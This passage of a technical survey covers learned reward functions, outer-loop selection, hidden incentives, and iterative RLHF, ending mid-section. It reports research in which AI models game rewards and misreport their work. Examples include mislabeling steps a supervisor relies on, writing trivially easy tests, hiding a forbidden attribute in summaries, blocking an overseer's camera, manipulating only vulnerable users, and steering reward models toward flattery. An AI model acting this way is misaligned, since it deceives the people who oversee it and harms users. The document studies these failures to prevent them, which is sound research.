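DERL's formulas can reward only what the four checks measure, which limits the wrong goals the outer loop can find. The designer can also read a formula before using it and quickly spot a fault that they would have little chance of finding in a network with a million weights. For example, one of the first eight ALFWorld formulas contained the term g1 × (g2 − 1)/2, and g1 appeared nowhere else. Since g2 is never above 1, completing a task could only lower the reward or leave it unchanged. The policy trained on this formula completed no validation tasks.

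Reading is most useful for faults that the score doesn't reveal. Another formula from the same run simplifies to

g1 + 0.2 × g2 + 0.6 × g3 − 5 × g4 − 5

The final −5 has no effect, because inner training only compares attempts. The penalty for well-labeled steps near the end is five times the reward for completing the task, so a failure with badly labeled final steps can earn far more than a success with well-labeled ones. The policy trained on this formula still scored 0.898, level with the best in the first four outer steps. Perhaps it quickly learned to mislabel its last actions, which made g4 the same for every attempt and left only success and the earlier steps to make a difference. Rewarding bad labels would be a serious fault if a supervisor relied on them to follow what the agent was doing, and the outer loop did not select against it. A designer who read the formula could reject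 it with almost no loss in score, because several harmless formulas scored about as well.

However, reading a reward function does not show how a model trained on it will behave. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 reward functions in Python for GSM8K and added each one to three fixed rewards for format and correct answers. The best function gave the full 3 points for any reasoning with at least three lines, regardless of content. A model could earn those points with three lines of filler, but the trained model didn't seem to exploit the reward in this simple way. It wrote about six lines on average, and its correct answers had more lines and more arithmetic than its wrong ones, which one would not expect from empty padding.

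Three of the other functions ruined training. With one of them, "efficiency_vs_accuracy", the F1 score was 0.059, compared with 0.609 with the fixed rewards alone. This score penalizes both wrong and unreadable answers. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, all three functions contained large penalties that applied whether or not the answer was correct. The researchers also ranked the candidates on the same test questions they used to report their results, so the best scores are probably somewhat inflated.

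### What a success rate leaves out

A formula can also look sensible because it shares a fault with the outcome measure. If the warehouse's outcome measure counts placements on shelves, a learned formula that rewards placements will seem reasonable to anyone who compares the two.

DERL's outcome measure on ALFWorld counts completed tasks, regardless of how the agent completed them. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined how much such a measure can miss by reviewing three language models' conversations on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that scores mainly whether the agent reached the right result. Between 27 and 78 percent of the reported successes involved a violation, such as breaking the company's rules, misstating its policies or claiming to have done something the agent had not. Another language model made most of these judgments, so the exact shares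 are uncertain. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own system, where a robot policy could get a high score by moving unnaturally and the text records would not show it.

To fix this, the designer would have to include violations in the validation score itself. Adding a fifth check for violations to DERL's formulas would not be enough, because the proposer decides the weight of every check. If violations made tasks easier to complete, formulas that ignored or even rewarded them would get higher validation scores.

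## How an outer loop can expose an unwanted incentive

A learner can raise its score by changing the task instead of getting better at it. Suppose a news site judges its recommender by how well it predicts clicks. The score improves if the recommender gets better at predicting, but also if readers become more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call any change in a learner's data that the learner itself causes auto-induced distributional shift. They show that adding an outer loop can make a learner exploit such a shift, even when the performance measure stays the same.

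The shift can be exactly what a designer wants. A good collision alarm changes its own data by making collisions rarer.

### Present, revealed and pursued

An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would learn the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise, it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behavior.

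If some readers' clicks are harder to predict than others', the news site's recommender has an incentive to drive those readers away. The incentive may stay hidden from a recommender that learns from one click at a time, because no single click shows who will visit next week. An outer loop that compares recommenders after many clicks could reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not pursue it, perhaps because working out which articles drive people away is too hard.

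Good behavior is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is hidden from the learner, since the learner may be unable to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues addressed this problem with two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### The two tests

In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step and tries to minimize its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction is 0 for both. But whenever the second prediction is above 0.5, the first number on the next step is exactly 0 instead of random. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zeros gives an average total error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the current step's error and removes 1 from the next step's, for an average of about 1.25 per step. A learner passes if it keeps predicting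 zeros.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The agent learns by REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so it is supposed to value only the present reward, and it passes the test by defecting. Defection is the desired behavior because cooperation here stands for giving up present reward to make future reward easier to earn, as a recommender would if it shaped its readers' tastes.

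### What population-based training changed

The outer loop in the main experiments was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After every interval of T inner steps, it replaced the worst 20 percent with copies of the best and randomly perturbed the learning rates. It ranked learners only by their performance on the last step of each interval.

This outer loop selects among learners without differentiating anything. It also copies the learners' weights, so it can spread a cooperating policy directly, whereas a meta-gradient for a reward can change the policy only through the reward.

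Gradient-based learners almost never failed either test without the outer loop, but often failed with it when the population was large. Shorter intervals made failure more common because they gave the outer loop more chances to select. Larger populations also made failure more common because they were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent to copy.

It may seem strange that ranking agents by a single reward favors cooperation, which lowers that reward. The reason is that nearly the same policy also chose the previous action. If a policy cooperates with probability c, its average reward on the last step is

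c − c/2 − 1/2 = (c − 1)/2

which rises with c. The ranking therefore favors the agents that cooperate most. REINFORCE avoids this error because it compares the actions available in one round, when the previous action is already settled.

An example adapted from the paper's appendix shows how selection removes defectors even with T = 1. Five agents cooperate and earn 0 until one starts defecting. It earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −0.5. The outer loop then copies the new defector over the old one, so there are still two defectors. Both now earn −0.5 while the three cooperators earn 0, so cooperators begin to replace them.

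Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over the interval. With this loop, the agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1. A short interval is therefore not a general safeguard, because it removes the incentive from this outer loop but strengthens its effect in another.

### Q-learning needs no outer loop

Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 failed the prisoner's dilemma test without an outer loop. The agent keeps an average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. After a run of cooperation, a defection earns 0.5, which can make defecting look better. Each further defection earns −0.5, which lowers the average for defecting until the agent goes back to cooperating. The two averages stay close together, and the agent cooperates most of the time.

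This happened to 10 of 30 agents, and some runs still showed the pattern after 50,000 steps. But it required an arranged start, with the previous action set to cooperation and the agent given a memory of one bad defection. Without these conditions, every agent learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior, but it gives little evidence of how often agents depart from that behavior in practice.

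### The simulated news site

The recommender experiment had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article raised their interest in that type of article, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Twenty small neural networks learned to predict clicks, and in half the trials population-based training copied the most accurate ones every ten steps.

Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually dominated the site.

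Some of this change would happen without any incentive. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which strengthens those tastes. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recenders at the same level of accuracy. Above about 60 percent accuracy, recommenders trained with selection caused more change than the others, and at low accuracy they caused less. This supports the idea that selection revealed an incentive, although the simulation assumes that recommendations change people. The result also required a fairly even mix of readers at the start, and loyalty that changed faster than interests.

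### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for the learner that takes its place, which is a competitor under population-based training. If N is larger than the number of steps between the outer loop's selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

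Swapping reduced failures to near the level of ordinary learners in both tests, and none of the 30 Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating. Swapping worked less well in small populations with short intervals. With ten agents and T = 1, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

On the news site, swapping combined with population-based training had no clear effect on how much the readers changed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and a slightly modified setup. Swapping slowed the change in readers' interests at first but eventually increased it, because learning from varied readers made the recommenders more accurate. They say the method fails in longer tasks because learners eventually return to copies they have already influenced, and because the copies become less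 alike over time.

### Which effects a meta-gradient counts

None of these experiments used a meta-gradient, but the prisoner's dilemma shows what would happen with one. Suppose the agent receives a learned bonus for cooperating, and the outer loop adjusts the bonus to increase the task reward over ten rounds. A larger bonus raises c, the probability of cooperating. The effect of c on the total depends on what the derivative includes:

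| Treatment of the previous action | Slope of total reward in c | Effect on the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Held at its recorded value | 10 × (−0.5) = −5 | Falls |
| Allowed to change with the policy | −5 + 9 = +4 | Rises |

The 9 appears because each of the first nine actions sets up the following round. Both rows use the same agent, task reward and number of rounds, but the outer loop produces opposite behavior in them.

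LIRPG would produce the second row if the ten rounds formed one episode, because it credits each action with the task return from the rest of the episode. The outer loop needs the sampling correction to count effects that appear only after a policy update. A program could also differentiate through a model of how the environment responds. If none of these applies, the meta-gradient gives no credit for changing the users or the data.

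The prediction test's threshold at 0.5 is a discrete step, so plain differentiation would miss the incentive even with a perfect model of the environment. Selection by score detects the incentive easily, which is a disadvantage when it is unwanted. DERL also relies on scores, but it avoided this danger because its policies could not alter the validation tasks.

Research on performative prediction, where data react to the model that predicts them, generally treats the missing term as a mistake. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) found that existing methods generally settle at a suboptimal point, where the loss is higher than it could be once the data have reacted. It added an estimate of how the data respond. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) estimates the ordinary gradient and the response separately, perturbing each model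 parameter to see how the data change. On the news site, however, the lower loss might come from narrower tastes, so the designer could want the "suboptimal" recommender.

A designer can include only part of the correction. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) splits the meta-gradient into terms for the agent's current policy, its own later learning and the learning of other agents. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) uses the same split. If the other agents are people, the third term gives the agent credit for influencing what they learn. A designer could drop that term and still reward the agent for exploring in ways that help its own later training.

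### Blocking a path on purpose

Programmers block a gradient path with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a value as a constant when differentiating. LIRPG does this with the old policy weights. The essay *Partial Agency* connects stop-gradients with short-sightedness because in both cases a system optimizes through some channels and ignores others. On this view, the specification includes the stop-gradients as well as the reward.

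The influence can still do harm when the path is blocked. According to *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a forecaster trained this way tends toward predictions that come true once people have reacted to them. Suppose that publishing a 10 percent chance of a bank failing keeps depositors calm, so the true chance stays at 10 percent, while publishing a 90 percent chance starts a run that raises the true chance to 90 percent. Both forecasts are accurate, and the training does not favor the harmless one.

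Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give a more explicit way to choose the paths. The designer marks part of the world as delicate, meaning it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent then maximizes its reward as if the delicate part developed the way it would under some default behavior.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent whose objective treats the person as still standing there gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path.

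In the news site simulation, the recommenders' ordinary training stayed the same, and only the score used for selection changed. The new score measured how well each recommender would have done if readers' interests had stayed at their starting values, or had developed under random recommendations. Readers' interests then changed less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. They still changed somewhat, because even random recommendations shift interests in this simulation. Removing the incentive to influence something, such as readers' interests, is enough only if it is also safe from side effects.

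The method also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot establish this, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. Someone also has to choose the default. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose preferences change, so that the same event can be good by their old standards and bad by their new ones. Scoring by readers' starting interests applies the old standards, so a recommender gets no credit for introducing someone to a subject they come to love.

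### Tests with language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the unit tests with language models, but several have examined parts of the problem. The most direct evidence comes from *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025). MONA trains each step only on its own reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later.

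In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid tests and another for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing also affected how the model wrote tests, and it learned to write correct but trivially easy ones. MONA used the same rewards but prevented the reward for passing from influencing how the model wrote tests. Models trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

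The reward itself can also restore the unwanted incentive. In another experiment, a model had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary. Ordinary training taught it to encode the nationality in the summary's tone, and MONA prevented this. But the behavior returned when approval of a summary depended on the decision a frozen model made from it. An outer loop that tuned the approval to improve final decisions would probably have the same effect, because it would make the reward for earlier steps depend on the results of later ones.

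*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines a grid game in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. In reference data released with the original work, the agent used this trick 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training and 0 percent after MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it did what the designer intended only 11.9 percent of the time, versus 99.9 percent under the perfect overseer. These runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have trained too little to find either behavior.

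Blocking a gradient may also leave the behavior in place, because a behavior that helps immediately will survive when the designer removes credit for its later benefits. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024, *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*) trained language models without passing gradients from later positions in a text to earlier ones. On an artificial task, they found clear evidence that ordinary training makes a model prepare information that only later positions need. On natural language, the results suggested that much of what helps later is already useful for the current word, though deliberate preparation increased with model size.

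Other developers create such paths on purpose. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) gives an agent credit in one episode for rewards in later ones, with a discount factor that sets how much. When the factor is zero, the agent gets credit only for rewards in the same episode. Every episode restarts from the same state, so the agent can use what it learned earlier but cannot benefit from changes it made to the environment. The same training on a live service would lack this protection, because users remember earlier conversations.

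*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) suggests what a model might do to those users. Models trained on approval from simulated users, with no outer loop, learned to manipulate them. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check based on average behavior could easily miss the manipulation.

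Deployment can also form an outer loop. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from a mostly Democratic audience and the other from a mostly Republican one. The two models in each pair then gave different answers to between 12 and 41 percent of new questions on which the parties disagree. In a smaller experiment with one run per condition, drawing all feedback from the general population cut the difference from 31.9 to 3.8 percent. Like context swapping, pooling feedback this way separates what a model learns from the audience it attracts. But no model in these experiments could gain by attracting an easier audience, so the experiments demonstrate a shift in the data without testing whether models have an incentive to cause it.

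Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, trained each generation of a model on earlier generations' plans, using a program to filter out the unsuccessful ones. After five generations, the model solved more than twice as many planning problems as the original in all three domains. The researchers proved that this kind of training is a special case of REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for every output that passes the filter. On the open web, people do the filtering when they choose which outputs to publish, and later models train on those outputs. If people share answers that flatter or persuade them, the loop rewards flattery and persuasion, even though no developer wrote down a reward or chose which effects should count.

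## Reward models retrained on the policy's own outputs

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models usually train a reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the developers adjust its parameters η until the scores predict the choices. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is

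P = 1/(1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y)))

so an answer that scores one point higher should win 73 percent of the time. The policy then trains to raise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers that people compared. Many developers therefore repeatedly collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and train the policy further. The reward model thus shapes the answers it is next trained on. Researchers treat this as a two-level problem, but they order the levels differently. Some choose the reward while anticipating how training on it will change the policy, and others choose the policy while anticipating how retraining on its answers will change the reward model.

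### Choosing the reward first

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, put the reward first. Inner training finds the best policy for the current reward, with parameters θ*(η). That policy produces pairs of trajectories, and people choose between them. The outcome measure V is the average of ℓ, the log probability that the reward model gives to the choice people actually made. Its gradient is

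dV/dη = E[∂ℓ/∂η] + E[ℓ × Σ ∇log π × dθ*/dη]

with the sum running over the actions in both trajectories. Ordinary retraining uses only the first average, which takes the comparisons as given. The second average covers the reward's effect on which trajectories people get to compare, so it does the job of the sampling correction. Implicit differentiation supplies dθ*/dη.

The experiments used simulated robots and a simulated teacher, which chose between trajectories according to a hidden true reward and sometimes made mistakes. On tasks such as walking, opening a door and pressing a button, the method needed up to 63 percent fewer samples than PEBBLE, a standard method that retrains the reward without the second average. In one test, the robot trained with PEBBLE got stuck at the door, while the robot trained with this method opened it.

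The theory requires a unique best policy for every reward. It also requires the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the slope of the inner objective can be small only where the policy is nearly as good as the best one. Chakraborty and colleagues write that common kinds of policy satisfy this condition, but *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* states that they generally don't unless inner training includes an entropy bonus. That paper's method adds such a bonus and gradually removes it. In a test with a small language model that wrote happy tweets, this worked better than keeping the bonus fixed.

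A more basic difficulty is that V measures how predictable the comparisons are, not how good the policy is. Suppose every attempt at a task either succeeds or fails, and people always prefer a success to a failure but choose with equal probability between two attempts with the same result. Let Δ be the reward for success minus the reward for failure. With an entropy bonus of strength 1 in inner training, the best policy succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

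| Reward difference Δ | Success rate | Outcome measure V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 |
| 1.2 | 77% | −0.54 |
| 5 | 99% | −0.68 |

When a policy nearly always succeeds, nearly all the preference labels on its outputs are coin flips, which no reward model can predict. Training with the full gradient therefore settles at a difference of about 1.2, and the policy fails almost a quarter of the time. People always prefer successes, so ordinary retraining keeps increasing the difference and ends with a better policy. The outer loop can improve the reward model's predictions by making the labels more predictable, just as the news site's recommender could raise its accuracy by making its readers more predictable. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* uses the same kind of outcome measure, along with an entropy bonus. The problem evidently did not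 dominate in the robot experiments, where the true return rose.

### Scoring the reward on fixed data

This incentive disappears if the outer loop scores the trained agent on data that the agent cannot change. *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) did this a year before Chakraborty and colleagues described their work as the first two-level formulation of RLHF. The agent learns a Q-function, which predicts future reward. The program copies the Q-function, updates the copy once with the current rewards, and tests whether the copy's predictions agree with people's recorded choices. It then differentiates through that update to adjust the reward.

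As in LIRPG, the result is an inner product of gradients. A situation's reward rises if a higher reward there would make the updated Q-function agree better with people's comparisons. Liu and colleagues also kept fitting the reward model to those comparisons in the usual way, because they considered both signals necessary. The method's advantage was greatest when labels were few.

*From Data to Rewards* also scores the trained policy by the probability it assigns to recorded data. In the simplest version of its example, the data have variance σ², the reward is −u times the squared distance between the policy's output and a recorded value, and inner training includes an entropy bonus of strength λ. The best u is λ/(2σ²), which is smaller for noisier data and gives the policy's outputs the same variance as the data.

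In both cases, the reward changes in response to the results of training on it. MeRLa, the method in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026), has no outer loop around reinforcement learning, although the paper describes one that learns a reward bonus, with RLHF as the inner loop. The algorithm fits the bonus to pairs of preferred and rejected answers from 64 groups of tasks, then freezes it before reinforcement learning begins, so the results of that training can't correct it. This is ordinary reward-model training with two additional terms, one that spreads out the scores and one that keeps the bonus close to a potential.

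The second term is supposed to preserve the best policy. That guarantee requires finished answers to have a potential of zero, but then, without discounting, every answer to a prompt gets the same bonus. MeRLa's main experiments used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt, so the bonus would cancel out. If finished answers can have any potential, the bonus can be any function of the answer, and the guarantee no longer holds.

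With MeRLa, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests instruction following, rose from 84.3 to 90.8 percent, and its score on MATH rose from 44.5 to 53.4 percent. The bonus must therefore have changed how training ranked the answers, probably by making the reward model more accurate. Chu acknowledges that the bonus is only approximately a potential and suggests that the deviation from an exact potential helps.

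### Choosing the policy first

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, reverse the order. The policy acts first, the reward model retrains on its answers, and the derivative passes through the reward model's training. The policy's objective is the score it will receive after the retraining:

F(θ) = J(θ, η*(θ))

Here J is the average score minus the penalty for drifting, and η*(θ) is the reward model that best fits the ratings of this policy's answers. The chain rule splits the gradient in two:

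dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂η × dη*/dθ

The first part is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part, which standard RLHF leaves out, is the steering term. It measures how the policy can raise its score by changing what the reward model learns.

To keep the mathematics simple, the main derivation assumes that people rate single answers. Let U(y) be the true utility of answer y, and let the reward model minimize the average of ½(r − U)². The steering term then becomes a policy gradient in which every answer earns a bonus:

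bonus(y) = [U(y) − r(y)] × [g · H⁻¹∇r(y)]

Here, ∇r(y) is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the reward parameters, g is the average of these gradients over the policy's answers, and H is the Hessian of the reward model's loss. The first bracket is positive if the answer's score is too low. The second is positive if raising this answer's score also raises the policy's average score. Their product is the rate at which the average score rises as this answer's weight in the retraining increases.

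Suppose an answer's score is too high and the answer resembles the policy's other answers. Retraining on it lowers its score and theirs, so its bonus is negative, which pushes a policy that follows the full gradient away from it. A policy that follows only the first part of the gradient lacks this push and moves toward answers with inflated scores. By the time retraining corrects those scores, the policy has found other answers with new scoring errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse. They also argue that retraining on such answers can reinforce the scoring errors instead of correcting them.

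### Better answers or more generous scores

The objective F contains the reward model's score, not the true utility, so a policy can raise F either by giving better answers or by changing the reward model so that it gives the same answers higher scores.

Under some conditions, the policy can raise its average score only by giving better answers. Suppose the reward model adds an adjustable constant to every score, has no regularization, and is fully retrained on accurate ratings of the current policy's answers. Its average score must then equal the average true utility, because otherwise changing the constant would reduce the squared error. F is therefore the average true utility minus the drift penalty, whatever the policy does. The steering term is exactly the difference between the gradient of the flawed scores and the gradient of the true utility.

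Without the constant, the policy can profit from bad answers. Consider a reward model with one adjustable number w, which gives polite answers a score of w and rude answers −w. The true utility is 1 for a polite answer and −5 for a rude one. Ignoring the drift penalty, retraining gives these results:

| Share of rude answers | w after retraining | Average score | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
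| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12.5% | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

The best policy for F is rude one time in eight. Training the reward model on those very bad answers increases w, which raises the scores of polite answers enough to outweigh the low scores of the rude ones. The bonus formula gives the same result. When the policy is always polite, a rude answer would score −1, which is 4 points too high. Training on that answer would raise w and so lower the answer's own score. Both brackets are therefore negative, and the bonus is +4. With the bonus, a rude answer is worth 3 to the policy and a polite one is worth 1, although the reward model alone ranks them correctly.

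RLHF on language models generally does not meet the conditions for the harmless case. Adding a constant to every score does not change comparisons, so comparisons do not determine the average score. Developers also keep older data and regularize their models. And if raters favor flattery, the most accurate reward model scores flattery higher, so the full gradient leads to flattery even when every other condition holds.

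Gauthier and colleagues write that the full objective corrects itself by discounting answers with inflated scores, but also that it gives a positive bonus to an answer that pushes the reward model to overestimate it. In an appendix, they call flattery an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model this way. They claim that anticipating the retraining can help where standard RLHF collapses, and they support this with experiments and a theorem about one case of standard RLHF. They do not prove that the policy that maximizes F has a higher true utility. As they point out, their practical correction penalizes inflated scores, but it does so because it changes the steering term.

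### A correction that changes the incentive

The exact derivation requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. There is then only one best reward model, and it moves smoothly as the policy changes. Neural networks generally violate this assumption. Gauthier and colleagues examined 81 points in the training of a small neural reward model and found that the loss curved downward in some direction at every one. The derivation also assumes that the reward model trains nearly to convergence between policy updates.

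Their method, foresighted policy optimization, adds an approximate bonus to the reward. It treats the inverse Hessian as 1 in every direction, uses the current reward model instead of the retrained one, and replaces the average gradient g with the gradient of the answer's own score. For squared error, this gives

approximate bonus(y) = −[r(y) − U(y)] × |∇r(y)|²

The squared length |∇r(y)|² cannot be negative, so an inflated score always lowers the bonus. In the example, both answers have a squared length of 1, and with a weight of 1 on the bonus, the values are:

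| What the policy is trained on | Polite answer | Rude answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 1 | −1 |
| Reward model plus exact bonus | 1 | 3 |
| Reward model plus approximate bonus | 1 | −5 |
| True utility | 1 | −5 |

The approximation removes the incentive to be rude because it counts only how retraining the reward model on an answer changes that answer's own score. The exact bonus counts the change in the scores of all the policy's answers, so it rewards a bad answer for raising the scores of the others.

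To check the approximation, Gauthier and colleagues compared the policy gradients from the steering correction with and without the inverse Hessian. The two pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, which supports dropping the inverse Hessian in that system. However, the loss was not convex, so even the version with the inverse Hessian was not a reliable measure of the true steering term. The comparison also does not test the replacement of g, which reverses the sign in the example.

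A drawback of the approximate bonus is that it contains the true utility. If γ is the weight on the bonus and γ|∇r(y)|² = 1, the corrected reward is r − (r − U) = U, and the reward model cancels out. For comparisons, the formula multiplies the reward model's error in predicting the preference by a product of two gradients. This product can be negative, so the sign of the result is no longer certain to match the sign of the error.

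### Two toy problems

In the simplest experiment, the policy chose a list of 50 numbers. The true utility peaked at 10 when the first three were 2 and the other 47 were 0, and it fell in every direction from that point. The reward model was a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so it could not represent a peak. Standard RLHF moved the other 47 numbers further and further from 0 to raise the reward model's score, which lowered the true utility. With the approximate bonus, the policy came close to the peak.

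Gauthier and colleagues prove a related result for an idealized version in which the policy finds the exact optimum in every round. The policy is then always proportional to the reward model's weights, and retraining only rescales those weights, so the policy never leaves the line it started on. It settles past the best point on that line. With the experiment's settings and a typical random start, the best point on the line is worth about 6.0 and the point where the policy settles is worth about 3.9, compared with 10 at the peak. This is a clear example of retraining failing to fix a reward model, but it depends on the reward model being too simple for the task.

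The experiment used a bonus weight of 0.1, and the squared length of the gradient at the peak is 12, so the corrected reward there is r − 1.2(r − U), which depends mostly on the true utility U. Unsurprisingly, a policy trained on something close to the true utility does better than one trained on a bad approximation of it.

The second experiment used ten numbers and a neural reward model with two layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, standard RLHF approached the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. The pattern held across five random seeds.

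In further tests, two changes largely prevented the collapse under standard RLHF without giving the policy access to the true utility. One was to use a larger reward model, with layers of 256 units. The other was to keep the small reward model but train it on every answer collected so far instead of the latest 50, although a memory of 500 answers did not reliably help. These results suggest trying a larger reward model and more complete data before a steering correction.

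### The Llama experiment

The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight short answers to one prompt. The program picked the answer with the highest score, trained the policy to imitate it, and retrained the reward model on a comparison between that answer and a reference answer. Only the reward model's last layer could change. The preference loss is convex in that layer's weights, so this experiment came closer to the theory's assumption than the neural toy problem did.

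Gauthier and colleagues tried two corrections. The oracle version used the true preferences to compute the reward model's error when it picked an answer. The lookahead version estimated the error from the change between the last two versions of the reward model, assuming that retraining usually reduces errors. For example, if an answer's lead over the reference answer had just shrunk, the lead had probably been too large.

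Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle version and standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead version and standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
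| Oracle version and lookahead version | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The corrections did not noticeably affect general knowledge, since all three models scored about 49 percent on MMLU.

The oracle version's lead is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. Its cause is less clear, because the "true" preferences came from a frozen copy of the original Llama model rather than from people. The more probable an answer was under that copy, the higher its utility. The oracle correction therefore favored answers that the original model might have written, much as a penalty for drifting from that model would. Its success on TruthfulQA may mean only that it preserved more of the original model's behavior. The published results include no comparison with the untrained model or with a policy that picked answers directly by their utility, either of which would have helped test this explanation.

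The oracle version's caution may also have contributed to the result. The judge had instructions to penalize confident false statements. In five of the ten examples that Gauthier and colleagues print, the oracle version replied that it had no information or could not provide any. One of those five questions asked for the name of the United Arab Emirates, which the other two models answered correctly.

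The lookahead version is the fairer test, and the usable one, because it did not use the true preferences to pick answers. The evidence that it works is weak. Its lead over standard RLHF has a one-sided p-value of 0.029, or about 0.057 two-sided. Each method had only one training run, so the p-values do not reflect variation between runs.

The estimate was more accurate than this result suggests. It had the same sign as the true error for 93 percent of the candidate answers, and for more than 99 percent of those with above-average errors. But it works only if retraining moves scores toward the truth. In its simplest form, the lookahead bonus is the recent change in an answer's score. If raters were gradually teaching the reward model to favor flattery, the scores of flattering answers would rise, and the bonus would favor those answers even more.

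A second way to estimate errors is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses disagreement to find comparisons that people should label. One language model is trained to write answers that keep disagreement low, and another sees each answer and is trained to write an alternative that maximizes disagreement. In small experiments with simulated preferences, this training produced more comparisons on which the reward models disagreed strongly and their average prediction was wrong. If people label these comparisons accurately, the errors that the policy finds help to correct the reward model. However, Formenti and colleagues note that the reward models may also agree on a wrong preference, and a search for disagreement will not find those errors.

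## What errors in the outcome measure do to a learned reward

The meta-gradient measures only how the learned reward affects the outcome measure V, so the outer loop ignores anything V omits unless it affects the score indirectly. Suppose the warehouse robot can also learn to drive fast near people, and V counts only the parcels left in the bay. The meta-gradient won't penalize the speeding itself, and if speeding clears the bay sooner, the outer loop will train the reward to encourage it.

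### How an error reaches the policy

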